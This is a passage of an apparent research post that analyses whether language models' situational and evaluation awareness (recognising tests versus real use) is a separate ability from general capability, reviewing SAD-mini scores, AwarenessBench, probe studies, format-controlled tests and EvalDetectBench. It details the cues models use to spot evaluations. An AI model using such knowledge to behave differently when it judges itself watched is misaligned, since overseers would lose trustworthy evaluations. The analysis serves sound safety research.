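| o1-preview | 135.2 | 75 | 70.8 | +4.2 |
| o1-mini | 136.4 | 71 | 71.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 79 | 79.6 | −0.6 |
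| *Claude Opus 4.5* | 149.9 | 85 | 82.6 | +2.4 |
| *DeepSeek R1 (January 2025)* | 139.3 | 56 | 74.1 | −18.1 |

The correlation across the seven models is 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.39 to 0.98. The fitted line is

predicted SAD-mini score = −37.5 + 0.80 × ECI

so ten more points of ECI go with about eight more percentage points on SAD-mini. Capability accounts for 78 percent of the variation in these scores, but the interval is compatible with anything from 15 to 97 percent.

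Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the weaker and stronger models. Among the first four models in the table, which lie within about eight ECI points of each other, it is only 0.31. But four models are too few to estimate the correlation with any precision, and its confidence interval runs from −0.93 to 0.98. The four-model figure also depends on the version of GPT-4. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version an ECI of 125.8, four points higher than the June version that TakeOverBench lists. With the March value, the correlation falls to 0.17 among the four models but stays at 0.88 across all seven.

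GPT-4o has the largest residual of the seven, at −6.3 points. This is too large to be chance variation from the limited number of questions. Inspect Evals' standard errors for Claude 3 Opus on the five SAD-mini tasks imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for its average score, and GPT-4o's is probably similar.

Uncertainty about GPT-4o's capability could explain its residual, however. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4o runs from 117.9 to 130.6. If the true value were 120.5, the line would predict almost exactly the score that GPT-4o got. The intervals for most models from 2023 and 2024 are similarly wide, so a residual of five or six points for one of these models is weak evidence of unusual self-knowledge.

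### What DeepSeek R1 does to the result

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the pattern well. Adding it to the seven models raises the correlation to 0.93, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.99. Adding DeepSeek R1 as well lowers the correlation to 0.71, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.93, and reduces the share of the variation that capability explains from 87 to 50 percent.

R1's score was unusually low for its release date, and its general capability, as measured by ECI, does not explain the shortfall. The first seven models typically score about 3.7 points away from the line fitted to them, while R1 scores 18 points below it.

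The index may overrate R1, which may well explain a little of the gap. R1 is an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of such models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the models look more capable than they are. But to fit the line with a score of 56 percent, R1 would need an ECI of about 117, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and the low end of Epoch AI's interval for R1 is 135.2.

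A difference in set-up could produce a gap this large much more easily. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. If the software cut that reasoning off, or failed to find the answer at the end of it, SAD's scoring rule would give R1 only the credit for a random guess on those questions. OpenAI's o1-preview also reasons before answering and scored 75 percent, so reasoning models can do well on the test. Counting R1's invalid answers would help check this explanation, but TakeOverBench publishes only the total score.

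Li and colleagues tested the May 2025 version of R1 on AwarenessBench, a broader benchmark that includes some questions adapted from SAD. Of 18 models, R1 had the second-highest score for self-awareness and the third-highest for what they call situational awareness. This evidence is indirect, because DeepSeek may have improved the model between January and May, and most of the AwarenessBench tasks are different. But it makes a lasting lack of self-knowledge in R1 less likely, and a problem with the SAD-mini run more likely.

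It is unclear whether the correlation should include R1. Excluding R1 because it doesn't fit the pattern would assume that there is no separate ability, since a capable model that does poorly on questions about itself is what we would expect to see if there were one. If R1 scored about 74 percent on a second run of SAD-mini, this table would contain hardly any evidence of a separate ability. A second score near 56 percent, with few invalid answers, would be the best evidence for one.

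### Adding the older models

A larger comparison can use 18 of TakeOverBench's 23 models. GPT-4 0125 Preview and davinci-002 have no matching ECI value. The table has a base and a chat version of each Llama 2 model, but Epoch AI lists only one value for each size, so this comparison uses the base versions. Some of the other matches are inexact. For example, the SAD-mini score for GPT-3.5 Turbo is for the June 2023 version, and the ECI value is for the November version.

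Across the 18 models, the correlation between SAD-mini and ECI is 0.86, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.95, and SAD-mini rises by 0.71 points per point of ECI. R1 is again the largest outlier, 15.5 points below the fitted line, and without it the correlation is 0.93. Using the chat versions of Llama 2 instead of the base versions raises the correlation only from 0.86 to 0.88.

The narrow interval overstates the strength of the evidence. Seven of the 18 models come from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and four from Meta, so they are far from independent. They also span a wide range of capability, from Llama 2 7B (ECI 94) to Claude Opus 4.5 (ECI 150), which inflates the correlation. Among the ten models with an ECI between 116 and 130, the correlation is 0.70, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.92.

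A narrower range of capability is enough to produce that drop, so the drop doesn't mean that SAD-mini measures something different in the middle of the range. It still matters to developers and safety researchers, who usually want to compare current models that are close competitors, because capability predicts the differences between those models' scores much less well.

Apart from R1, SAD-mini looks like an ordinary capability benchmark. Its correlation with ECI is about the same as the median for the benchmarks used to compute ECI (0.90), even though SAD-mini is not one of them. This result is limited, however, because SAD-mini leaves out self-prediction, recognition of one's own text and acting on self-knowledge, where one would most expect a separate ability to show up.

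### How far to trust the SAD-mini table

TakeOverBench is a secondary source that refers readers to the SAD project's website to verify its scores. It has at least some errors or odd conventions, such as dating all the Llama 2 models to February 2024, whereas Epoch AI dates them to July 2023. It also does not give the settings behind each score.

TakeOverBench's scores for the older Claude 3 models look more like scores without the situating prompt than with it. In the Inspect Evals re-tests, Claude 3 Haiku averaged 55.4 percent across the five tasks without the prompt, close to the 54 percent that TakeOverBench lists. Claude 3 Opus averaged 72.5 percent with the prompt, compared with 67 percent in TakeOverBench's table. These re-test averages count every task equally. Counting every question equally gives 51.9 percent for Haiku and 73.9 percent for Opus.

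The later entries may have been tested differently. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested with the prompt and the older models without it, the newest models would have gained several points unrelated to capability, making both the slope and the correlation too high. If R1 was the only recent model tested without the prompt, the missing prompt would explain part of its shortfall.

SAD-mini also has a floor of roughly 40 percent, which is what a model would score by guessing on every task. The weakest models in the table score between 39 and 42 percent, so their scores indicate very little about what they know. This flattens the line at the low end and is one likely reason the slope is lower with 18 models than with seven.

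The ceiling is more of a problem for current models, because they reach it on some tasks before others. In the Inspect Evals run, Claude 3 Opus already scored between 84 and 95 percent on the three facts and influence tasks, but only 47 and 52 percent on the two stages tasks. A model with perfect scores on facts and influence and Claude 3 Opus's stages scores would average about 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85 percent overall, so if every task counts equally, it must have averaged more than 60 percent on stages, even if it got everything else right.

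SAD-mini therefore measures different abilities at different score levels. Between 50 and 70 percent, models can gain a lot by learning more facts about language models and applying them to themselves. Above 80 percent, they can gain further only by getting better at telling where text comes from, which is much closer to evaluation awareness. The same residual of +3 could therefore reflect quite different abilities in a weak model and a strong one.

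Inspect Evals suggests that SAD-lite, which has 13 of the 16 tasks, would help with saturation because its questions are harder. But it takes more work to run, and few people seem to publish results for it. TakeOverBench uses SAD-mini partly because of cost and partly because SAD has no leaderboard with recent models. Its newest entry is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. SAD scores for the leading models of 2026 appear to be unavailable, so the comparison leaves out the models for which saturation matters most.

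### Contamination and wording

Most of SAD has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the questions and answers in training. This contamination would make the link between SAD scores and capability look stronger than it is, because newer models are usually more capable and have also had more opportunity to see the questions. Their scores would rise along with ECI even if their knowledge of themselves had not improved.

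Laine and colleagues kept 64 of the influence questions private, according to Inspect Evals. Comparing a model's scores on the private and public questions would test directly for contamination. With only 64 two-option questions, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right, so the test would detect only a large difference.

Another method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A model that has memorised a question will predict its exact words unusually well. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* compares perplexity on SAD's questions about testing and real use with perplexity on other SAD questions. This could reveal that a model has seen one set and not the other. It would be less useful if the model had seen the whole dataset, because perplexity would then be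 low for both.

Scores on these questions can also depend heavily on their wording. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that rewriting SAD's questions about testing and real use pushed a model's accuracy below chance. Yet a probe trained only on the original wording still separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the information was still in the model's activations even though its answers had become unreliable. The rewrites were deliberate attacks, and ordinary differences in wording probably matter far less. Even so, a low SAD score may reflect the wording of the questions as much as the model's ability to distinguish testing from real use.

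The same study provides rare experimental evidence on whether these answers depend on general ability. The researchers shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the direction that separates testing from real use. This changed how well the model told the two apart on SAD, and random shifts did not reproduce the effect. Its accuracy on 500 MMLU questions fell only from 61.4 to 60.2 percent. This counts against the idea that recognizing tests and answering general-knowledge questions are simply one ability inside the model, but it doesn't show that the two vary separately among models as developers train them.

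### AwarenessBench and the claim of a distinct capability

AwarenessBench is a recent attempt to measure awareness separately from capability. Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering 15 abilities in four groups: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. They calculate the total score by averaging the abilities within each group and then averaging the four groups. Three of the 15 abilities use material from SAD, and they account for only about 19 percent of the total score.

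Li and colleagues base their case that awareness is distinct on models that are closely matched on other benchmarks. Their main example is R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which they say have almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena but differ by 24.2 points in overall awareness. That gap is inconsistent with their statement that all 18 models scored between 45.8 and 66.1, a range of only 20.3 points. An appendix gives the two models scores of 61.2 and 44.2, a difference of 17.0.

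A gap of 17 points is still large, but picking out pairs exaggerates how distinct awareness is from capability. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and unless awareness and capability correlate almost perfectly, some pairs that match on one will differ a lot on the other. A correlation across all the models would be more informative, but Li and colleagues don't report one between awareness scores and either Chatbot Arena or GPQA-Diamond.

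Thirteen of the models also have ECI values, which makes it possible to estimate the relationship. Using the scores in the appendix gives these results:

| AwarenessBench score | Correlation with ECI (13 models) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall awareness | 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| Self-awareness | 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.94 |
| "Situational awareness" | 0.68 | 0.20 to 0.89 |

Overall awareness scores correlate fairly strongly with general capability scores, which makes it hard to justify calling awareness "a distinct capability" without qualification. The situational part has the lowest correlation, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Most of that part also has little to do with the model itself. The self-awareness part is closer to what SAD measures, and capability predicts it about as well as it predicts the total score.

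These correlations also have problems. The overall scores differ between the appendix and the main text, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61.1 in the former and 66.1 in the latter. The test settings don't always match either. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, but Epoch AI's value is for high effort. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the calculation uses the scores with reasoning on.

R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B look different on this measure. Their ECI values are 141.7 and 139.3, and a line fitted to the 13 models predicts that their overall awareness scores will differ by less than two points. R1 scores 8 points above the line and the Qwen model scores 7 below it. Li and colleagues are therefore right that general capability doesn't fully determine the score, although their example makes the two seem less closely related than they are.

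They also argue that no single kind of awareness dominates, because models differ more in their scores for each group than in their total scores. The standard deviations are 6.8 to 9.6 points for the groups and 6.5 for the total. But an average always varies less than its parts typically do, unless the parts are perfectly correlated. If the four groups each had a standard deviation of 8 points and were uncorrelated, the total would have a standard deviation of only 4. A value of 6.5 implies an average correlation of about 0.55 between the groups, so AwarenessBench seems to have a substantial common factor.

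Some individual abilities don't fit that factor. The correlations between pairs of abilities range from −0.70 to 0.91, and two abilities tend to get worse as the total score rises: reporting which conditions the model used to solve a problem, and giving consistent answers to personal questions such as its favourite ice cream flavour. It isn't obvious that a highly self-aware model should always name the same flavour, so a low score on that task may not indicate poor self-knowledge.

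Li and colleagues found that models beat guessing by an unusually large margin on questions about what a model can plausibly do, many of which come from SAD. They speculate that this may be due to safety training and developers' instructions to deny having human experiences. If so, developers can raise these scores without making a model more capable in general.

Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning usually helps models with hard problems, but here the self-awareness score was lower with reasoning (56.3) than without it (65.9), as was the situational score (40.5 against 44.1). With only one model and no reported error margins, this could be an accident of the set-up. But this kind of comparison could separate self-knowledge from problem-solving, because the underlying model stays the same.

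## Whether recognising a test grows with model size

Researchers have studied evaluation awareness more closely than any other part of situational awareness, and several groups have asked whether it grows with model size, which is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Size can serve as a rough stand-in for general capability because developers publish it for most open-weight models, and larger models in a family usually do better on most benchmarks.

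Size is only a rough measure of capability, however. Training on more or better text can make a model more capable without making it larger. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, also improves many scores without adding parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text they process, so it isn't obvious whether to count all the parameters or only those used. Size is most informative within a single family, where the models share much of their design and training.

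### The power-law claim

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness rises predictably with model size. They studied 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They built a probe for every layer of each model, using the method that Nguyen and colleagues had used on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes were based on 203 short synthetic questions, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, each with a "testing" answer and a "deployment" answer. Each probe's direction was the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. They then scored the probes on SAD's 400 questions about testing and real use, and kept the best layer for each model.

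Their measure is how far the best probe's AUROC lies from 0.5, and they say that it follows a power law:

distance from 0.5 = a × size^b

Later papers have often taken it for granted that recognising a test grows with model size. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite it as a reason to expect the problem won't recede, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites it as an established result.

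The evidence is weaker than these citations suggest. Outside Alibaba's Qwen family, the paper names only ten models: five Gemma 3 models from Google, two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, two Phi-3 models from Microsoft and one GPT-OSS model from OpenAI. The Qwen models probably make up the rest of the 15, and Chaudhary and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. That leaves Gemma 3 as the only family with more than two sizes, and its largest model (27B) departs from the family's trend. The text gives no exponent or measure of how well the curve fits.

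An appendix shows that the Qwen models don't become more evaluation-aware as they get larger. Chaudhary and colleagues justify excluding Qwen by citing the unusual layers where its signal appears and reports that Qwen models were trained on some benchmarks. Those reports concerned mathematics benchmarks, not SAD. Contamination is also an odd explanation for the missing trend, because larger models generally memorise more. If Qwen had been trained on SAD, one would expect its larger models to score too high, which would make the trend steeper.

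Another problem is that the measure uses only an AUROC's distance from 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.30 ranks real use as more test-like than tests, yet it counts as much as a probe with 0.70. The sign is ignored because the method builds each probe from activations at the answer but scores it on activations averaged over a whole prompt, which leaves the sign with no fixed meaning. Distance from 0.5 can therefore show that the two kinds of prompt differ inside the model, but not that the model treats SAD's test questions as similar to the synthetic questions about testing, which is what one would want from a measure of awareness. Heidari and colleagues did find AUROC values below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

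Taking the best layer also favours larger models because they have more layers. With 400 evenly split prompts, the best of 25 unrelated, uninformative probes would typically score about 0.065 away from 0.5, and the best of 80 about 0.077. This bias is too small to produce much of a trend, especially since neighbouring layers give similar results.

Even a good fit would have limited use for forecasting, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.15 for a 1B model and 0.32 for a 70B model, the exponent would be about 0.18, and the curve would reach a perfect score at roughly 850B and predict impossible values after that. The results also depend on details unrelated to size. Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates (the standard text placed around a user's message), and the default template gave a substantially stronger signal than the other two.

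### More sizes from the same families

A trend within a model family is hard to see from only one or two models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, by the independent researcher Archit Manek, covers six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Manek used the same kind of probe on the same 400 SAD questions. He also asked each model directly whether each prompt more likely came from an evaluation or from deployment. In the table, depth runs from 0 percent at the start of the network to 100 percent at the end.

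| Model | Best probe AUROC | Depth of best layer (%) | Accuracy when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30 | 50.7 |
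| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43 | 51.5 |

AUROC doesn't rise smoothly with model size in either Qwen or Gemma. An AUROC near 0.75 on 400 questions has a standard error of about 0.024, so the gap between Qwen's 14B and 32B models could easily be chance, but the drop of 0.10 between its 3B and 7B models probably isn't. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size is −0.55, with a 95 percent interval from −0.87 to 0.07. This is a poor fit for a law in which evaluation awareness increases with size, though it doesn't establish that larger models are less evaluation-aware.

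The depths of the best layers also cast doubt on the reasons for excluding Qwen. In both Qwen and Gemma, the best layer is late in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Chaudhary and colleagues had found the best layer at layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B and layer 2 in Qwen-2.5-32B, and treated both as anomalies. With more sizes tested, the shift to earlier layers looks more like a pattern in several families as models grow.

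Manek ran two checks for whether the models had been trained on SAD itself. In the first, he gave each model the first 60 percent of each of 50 SAD questions and compared its continuation with the real one. Overlap scores were low for every model, from 0.114 to 0.158 where 1 is a perfect match, and Qwen's were similar to the others. The second check compared perplexity, and all 11 models predicted the questions about testing and real use less well than other SAD questions, although the two sets of questions partly overlap. Neither check would detect a model that had been trained on a lot of text about AI testing but not on SAD.

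Gemma's decline is uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, the 2026 study of 37 open models by Nayan and colleagues, includes probe results for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. AUROC rises with size, from 0.675 to 0.755 for the base models and from 0.687 to 0.707 for the instruction-tuned ones. The study also found a high value for Llama 3.2 1B, with 0.860 for the instruction-tuned version, close to Manek's 0.873. Both figures exceed the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues obtained with this method from a Llama model about 70 times as large.

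Nayan and colleagues list 36 such probe results for models of 0.5B to 14B, counting some models twice because they can run with or without reasoning. The correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size is −0.05, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.28, so a strong upward trend within this range seems very unlikely. These models cover a narrower range of sizes than the original 15, so a difference that appears only at 70B would not show up.

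A low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the information. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the probe built from synthetic questions reached 0.707 on SAD, far below the near-perfect score of the probe that Nayan and colleagues trained directly on SAD's questions. Some of this gap may come from quirks of SAD that the directly trained probe learned. Even so, the synthetic-question probe seems to measure how well one direction transfers from synthetic questions to SAD, and there is no obvious reason for that to increase steadily with model size.

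### Instruction tuning matters more than size

The main test in the 37-model study uses models' answers instead of their activations. Nayan and colleagues showed each model 500 chat transcripts, asked whether each one came from an evaluation or real use, and calculated an AUROC from the answers. The models came from seven families and ranged from 0.5B to 32B parameters. Twenty-four of the 37 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, below the human annotators and the two closed models listed for comparison.

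Larger models are only slightly better at recognising tests. AUROC rises by about 0.07 with each tenfold increase in parameters, and models of 2B or less are close to chance. Instruction tuning adds between 0.05 and 0.17 at a fixed size, with the largest gains for Gemma 2 9B (0.17) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.15). On the study's trend, a model would have to be between 5 and 270 times larger to gain as much from size alone.

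Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is much cleaner than comparing models across families, because the two versions share the same original training. But it doesn't prove that tuning teaches models to recognise tests. A base model may score badly because it doesn't treat the question as something to answer, in which case tuning would improve its score on almost any question-answering test.

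The study's probe results point towards that explanation. Across 11 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the best probe's AUROC in four and lowered it in seven. The average change was −0.002, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.05. So tuning improved the answers without making the distinction easier to read from the activations. In contrast, Heidari and colleagues found that probes improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They studied two Olmo models whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, and their probes could already separate tests from real use in the base models. But two models from one family are too few to outweigh the average over 11 pairs, and the two studies built their probes from different prompts.

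Writing out their reasoning before answering, which is optional for Qwen3 models, made no reliable difference: it changed AUROC by less than 0.015 at every size. Since reasoning usually helps with difficult mathematics and coding, this is some evidence that recognising a test depends on something other than problem-solving. It could also mean that the transcripts contain only a few obvious cues and that thinking longer reveals no others.

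### Recognising a test or recognising its format

In most of these studies, the tests look like benchmark questions and the real use looks like chat, so a model or a probe can separate the two by layout alone, without a concept of a test.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined this by varying format and purpose independently. The four sets of prompts were ordinary benchmark questions, conversational items from a dialogue benchmark, real users' requests to a chatbot, and some of those requests rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from users' requests of similar length, and another on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

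| Prompts | Usual training (%) | Training on all four sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

Rewriting users' requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the usual probe, so it had learned to detect format rather than formality.

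Devbunova seems too generous in concluding from the second probe's success that it learned the underlying distinction between testing and real use. The conversational test items all came from one dataset, and one language model wrote all the rewritten requests, so a probe could do well by detecting the text's source. When Devbunova ran the probe on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, it classified every one as real use.

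Nayan and colleagues used the same four-way design to test models' answers, with 5,733 prompts and 32 usable runs. Most of the apparent ability disappeared. Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Gemma 3 1B Instruct, one of the smallest models in the study, had the best score, 0.622. Among the study's ten published examples, no model of 7B or more scored above 0.508. Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, far below chance, as happens when a model follows format on prompts where format is misleading.

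One could object that format is good evidence that a prompt is a test. Real users rarely send multiple-choice questions, and a person who received one would also suspect a test. Controlling for format removes a cue that a sensible model ought to use. It also makes the labels debatable, since a user's request rewritten as a multiple-choice question no longer looks much like real use.

This objection is fair if the concern is that models will behave differently on benchmarks, because a model could do that by reacting to format alone. It is much less persuasive if the score is supposed to measure situational awareness. Recognising a multiple-choice layout takes no knowledge of what the model is or how developers test it, and a very simple text classifier could do it.

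Controlling for format doesn't remove all of the signal inside the model, however. On the same prompts, probes built from synthetic questions still scored between 0.631 and 0.752 on ten Gemma models. The scores show no clear trend with size. The probes scored 0.665 and 0.728 on the two 12B models, and 0.697 and 0.745 on the two 1B models.

### Whether evaluation awareness is one trait

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 32 to 36 models, and only 1 of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. If evaluation awareness were a single ability, models that did well on one measure should tend to do well on the others. The measures included the transcript test, the format-controlled test, the strength of the probe signal on SAD, how easily rewriting a prompt changes a model's answers, and how much the framing of a harmful request changes a model's willingness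 to comply.

That count somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the six measures aren't all meant to measure the same thing. Some measure how easily rewriting or framing changes a model's behaviour, and a model could recognise tests well and still be easy to sway. The correlations between measures of how well a model can tell a test from real use matter more. The transcript test correlated at −0.18 with the format-controlled test and at −0.11 with the probe signal.

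With this many models, the 95 percent intervals around those two figures extend only up to about 0.2, so even moderate agreement is unlikely. Measurement noise explains little of the lack of agreement, since correcting for reliabilities as low as 0.7 and 0.8 would only change −0.11 to −0.15. Scores on capability benchmarks correlate far more strongly with each other, even when the benchmarks test subjects as different as medicine and mathematics.

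This makes it harder to find a part of awareness that general capability doesn't explain, because each test has its own residual. Suppose the transcript test and the format-controlled test each correlated at 0.40 with general capability. Since they correlate at −0.18 with each other, the formula for partial correlation implies that their residuals would correlate at about −0.40. A model that scored higher on one test than its capability predicted would tend to score lower than predicted on the other, and an average of the two residuals would describe neither. No single residual can therefore measure evaluation awareness, let alone situational awareness as a whole.

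It also means that a low correlation with capability is not enough to show a separate ability. The correlation could be low because the test measures awareness, because it measures sensitivity to layout, or because of some quirk of the prompts. Evidence for a separate ability would need at least two quite different tests whose residuals correlate.

The one significant correlation was strong, at −0.79. Models better at telling evaluations from real use in transcripts were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests. The correlation was −0.77 after adjusting for size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. Nayan and colleagues conclude that size doesn't explain the link. But they adjusted for parameter count, not for a capability score, and a generally more capable model might be better at both tasks. Adjusting for ECI or a similar capability index could show whether any of the link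 remains.

The fragmentation may also depend on the methods. Scores on AwarenessBench's four groups of abilities, all based on models' answers, correlate moderately, so similar methods may agree better. Probe results tend to disagree with models' answers. Across Manek's 11 models, probe AUROC and accuracy when asked have a correlation of −0.09. The strongest probe signal came from Llama 3.2 1B, which answered at chance level and gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the questions.

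Verbalised evaluation awareness doesn't follow the internal signal closely either. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7B to 49B parameters and compared, prompt by prompt, a probe's score with how clearly the response mentioned that the model might be under test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in either direction, at any layer of any model. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no such remark, which makes a high correlation hard to obtain. The frequency of these remarks had no consistent relation to model size. They appeared in 3.2 percent of Olmo 3's responses at 7B and 6.1 percent at 32B, but in 5.4 percent of Qwen3's at 8B and 5.3 percent at 32B. They were rarest in the largest model, the 49B Nemotron, at 0.2 percent of responses.

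A model can also remark that it may be in a test without believing it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) note in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models often mention a possible test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real.

### Whether small open models speak for frontier models

These results come from models of 32B or less, except for a 70B model in the original power-law study and Heidari and colleagues' 49B model. The models whose behaviour under test most worries developers are far more capable, and an ability that is weak and inconsistent in small models could become strong and coherent in large ones. For this reason, Manek lists the 32B limit as a weakness of his study.

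*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, provides the best evidence so far on larger models. The researchers gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the output was likely to serve a user or to be scored. Each transcript's score is the share of questions the model answered with "evaluation".

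All 12 models did much better than chance, with AUROC values from 0.76 to 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.80 for GPT-5.1 and 0.83 for GPT-5.4, and Google's from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.88 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.89 for Opus 4.6. Four large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Even the lowest of these scores is above the best in the 37-model study, although the transcripts and questions differ.

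These results strongly suggest that evaluation awareness does not stay weak as models improve. They are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the closed models' developers don't publish model sizes and models within a family also differ in training. Anthropic markets Opus as a larger model than Sonnet, but the scores of the two 4.6 models, both released in February 2026, differ by only 0.01. The large gap is between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which differ in both release date and tier.

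The choice of method can change these scores by as much as they differ between models. Using a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions for each model. In a separate experiment, all six models rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by the other five, and the writer's identity accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings. Partly correcting for this raised AUROC by a further 0.03 to 0.07.

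Frontier models also differ in what they classify as a sign of a test. One transcript contained a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a statement that the final message would be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, whereas GPT-5.4 classified the request as practical work on the grounds that real workplaces review work too. Both readings are reasonable, so a lower score may partly reflect a different classification of ambiguous cases.

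EvalDetectBench doesn't vary format and purpose independently. Most of its evaluation transcripts are chat-style, with many short questions and answers, while a larger share of its real-use transcripts are long coding sessions, so layout could contribute to the high scores. It is also unknown whether another method would agree with the frontier models' scores, since outside researchers can't build probes for closed models. But they could give the 12 models Devbunova's four sets of prompts. If the stronger models still recognised tests that were formatted like real use, the results from small models would be much less relevant to them.

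## How training choices move the scores

Two models from different companies differ in their data, size, training methods and much else, so there is no way to tell from a residual alone which difference is responsible. Comparing one model before and after a single training step is far more informative, as long as someone also measures what the step did to general capability. The part of the change that capability leaves unexplained is

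change in residual = change in awareness score − b × change in capability

where b is the slope of the line that predicts awareness from capability. With the slope of 0.80 from the seven-model SAD-mini comparison, a step that raised a model's ECI by 3 points should raise its SAD-mini score by 2.4 points. If the score rose by 8 points instead, the other 5.6 would reflect something specific to that step, or a problem with the measurement.

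### Chat tuning

Laine and colleagues reported that chat models outperform their base models on SAD but not on general-knowledge tests. This comparison comes close to testing whether SAD scores measure something beyond general capability, because a chat model and its base model share all of their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The result is also expected, since chat training rewards a model for describing itself as an AI assistant and teaches it very little chemistry or history.

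The SAD-mini scores that TakeOverBench lists for three pairs of Llama 2 models don't show the same pattern:

| Size | Base model (%) | Chat model (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47 | 39 | −8 |
| 13B | 42 | 49 | +7 |
| 70B | 50 | 51 | +1 |

The average change is zero, but the changes at 7B and 13B are too large to be chance variation from the choice of questions. SAD-mini has enough questions that the difference between two scores should have a standard error of only about 1.3 points.

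The 7B pair looks suspicious, though. The 7B chat model's score of 39 percent is about what it would get by guessing, so it may have refused many questions or answered them in the wrong format. The 7B base model also beats the 13B base model by five points, which is odd. If the table swapped the two 7B scores by mistake, the correct scores would rise steadily with size in both columns, and the chat model would win at every size, by 8, 7 and 1 points. This is only a guess, but the release dates in the table's Llama 2 entries are odd too. As they stand, the three pairs are weak evidence for or against an effect of chat tuning.

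Even a clean advantage on SAD would not fully settle whether it measures something beyond general capability, because general knowledge is the part of capability that chat tuning is least likely to change. Other parts do change. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the 1B model's average benchmark score from 36.9 to 40.6. DPO is a stage of chat training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A broad capability index might therefore predict some of the improvement on SAD that a knowledge test would miss.

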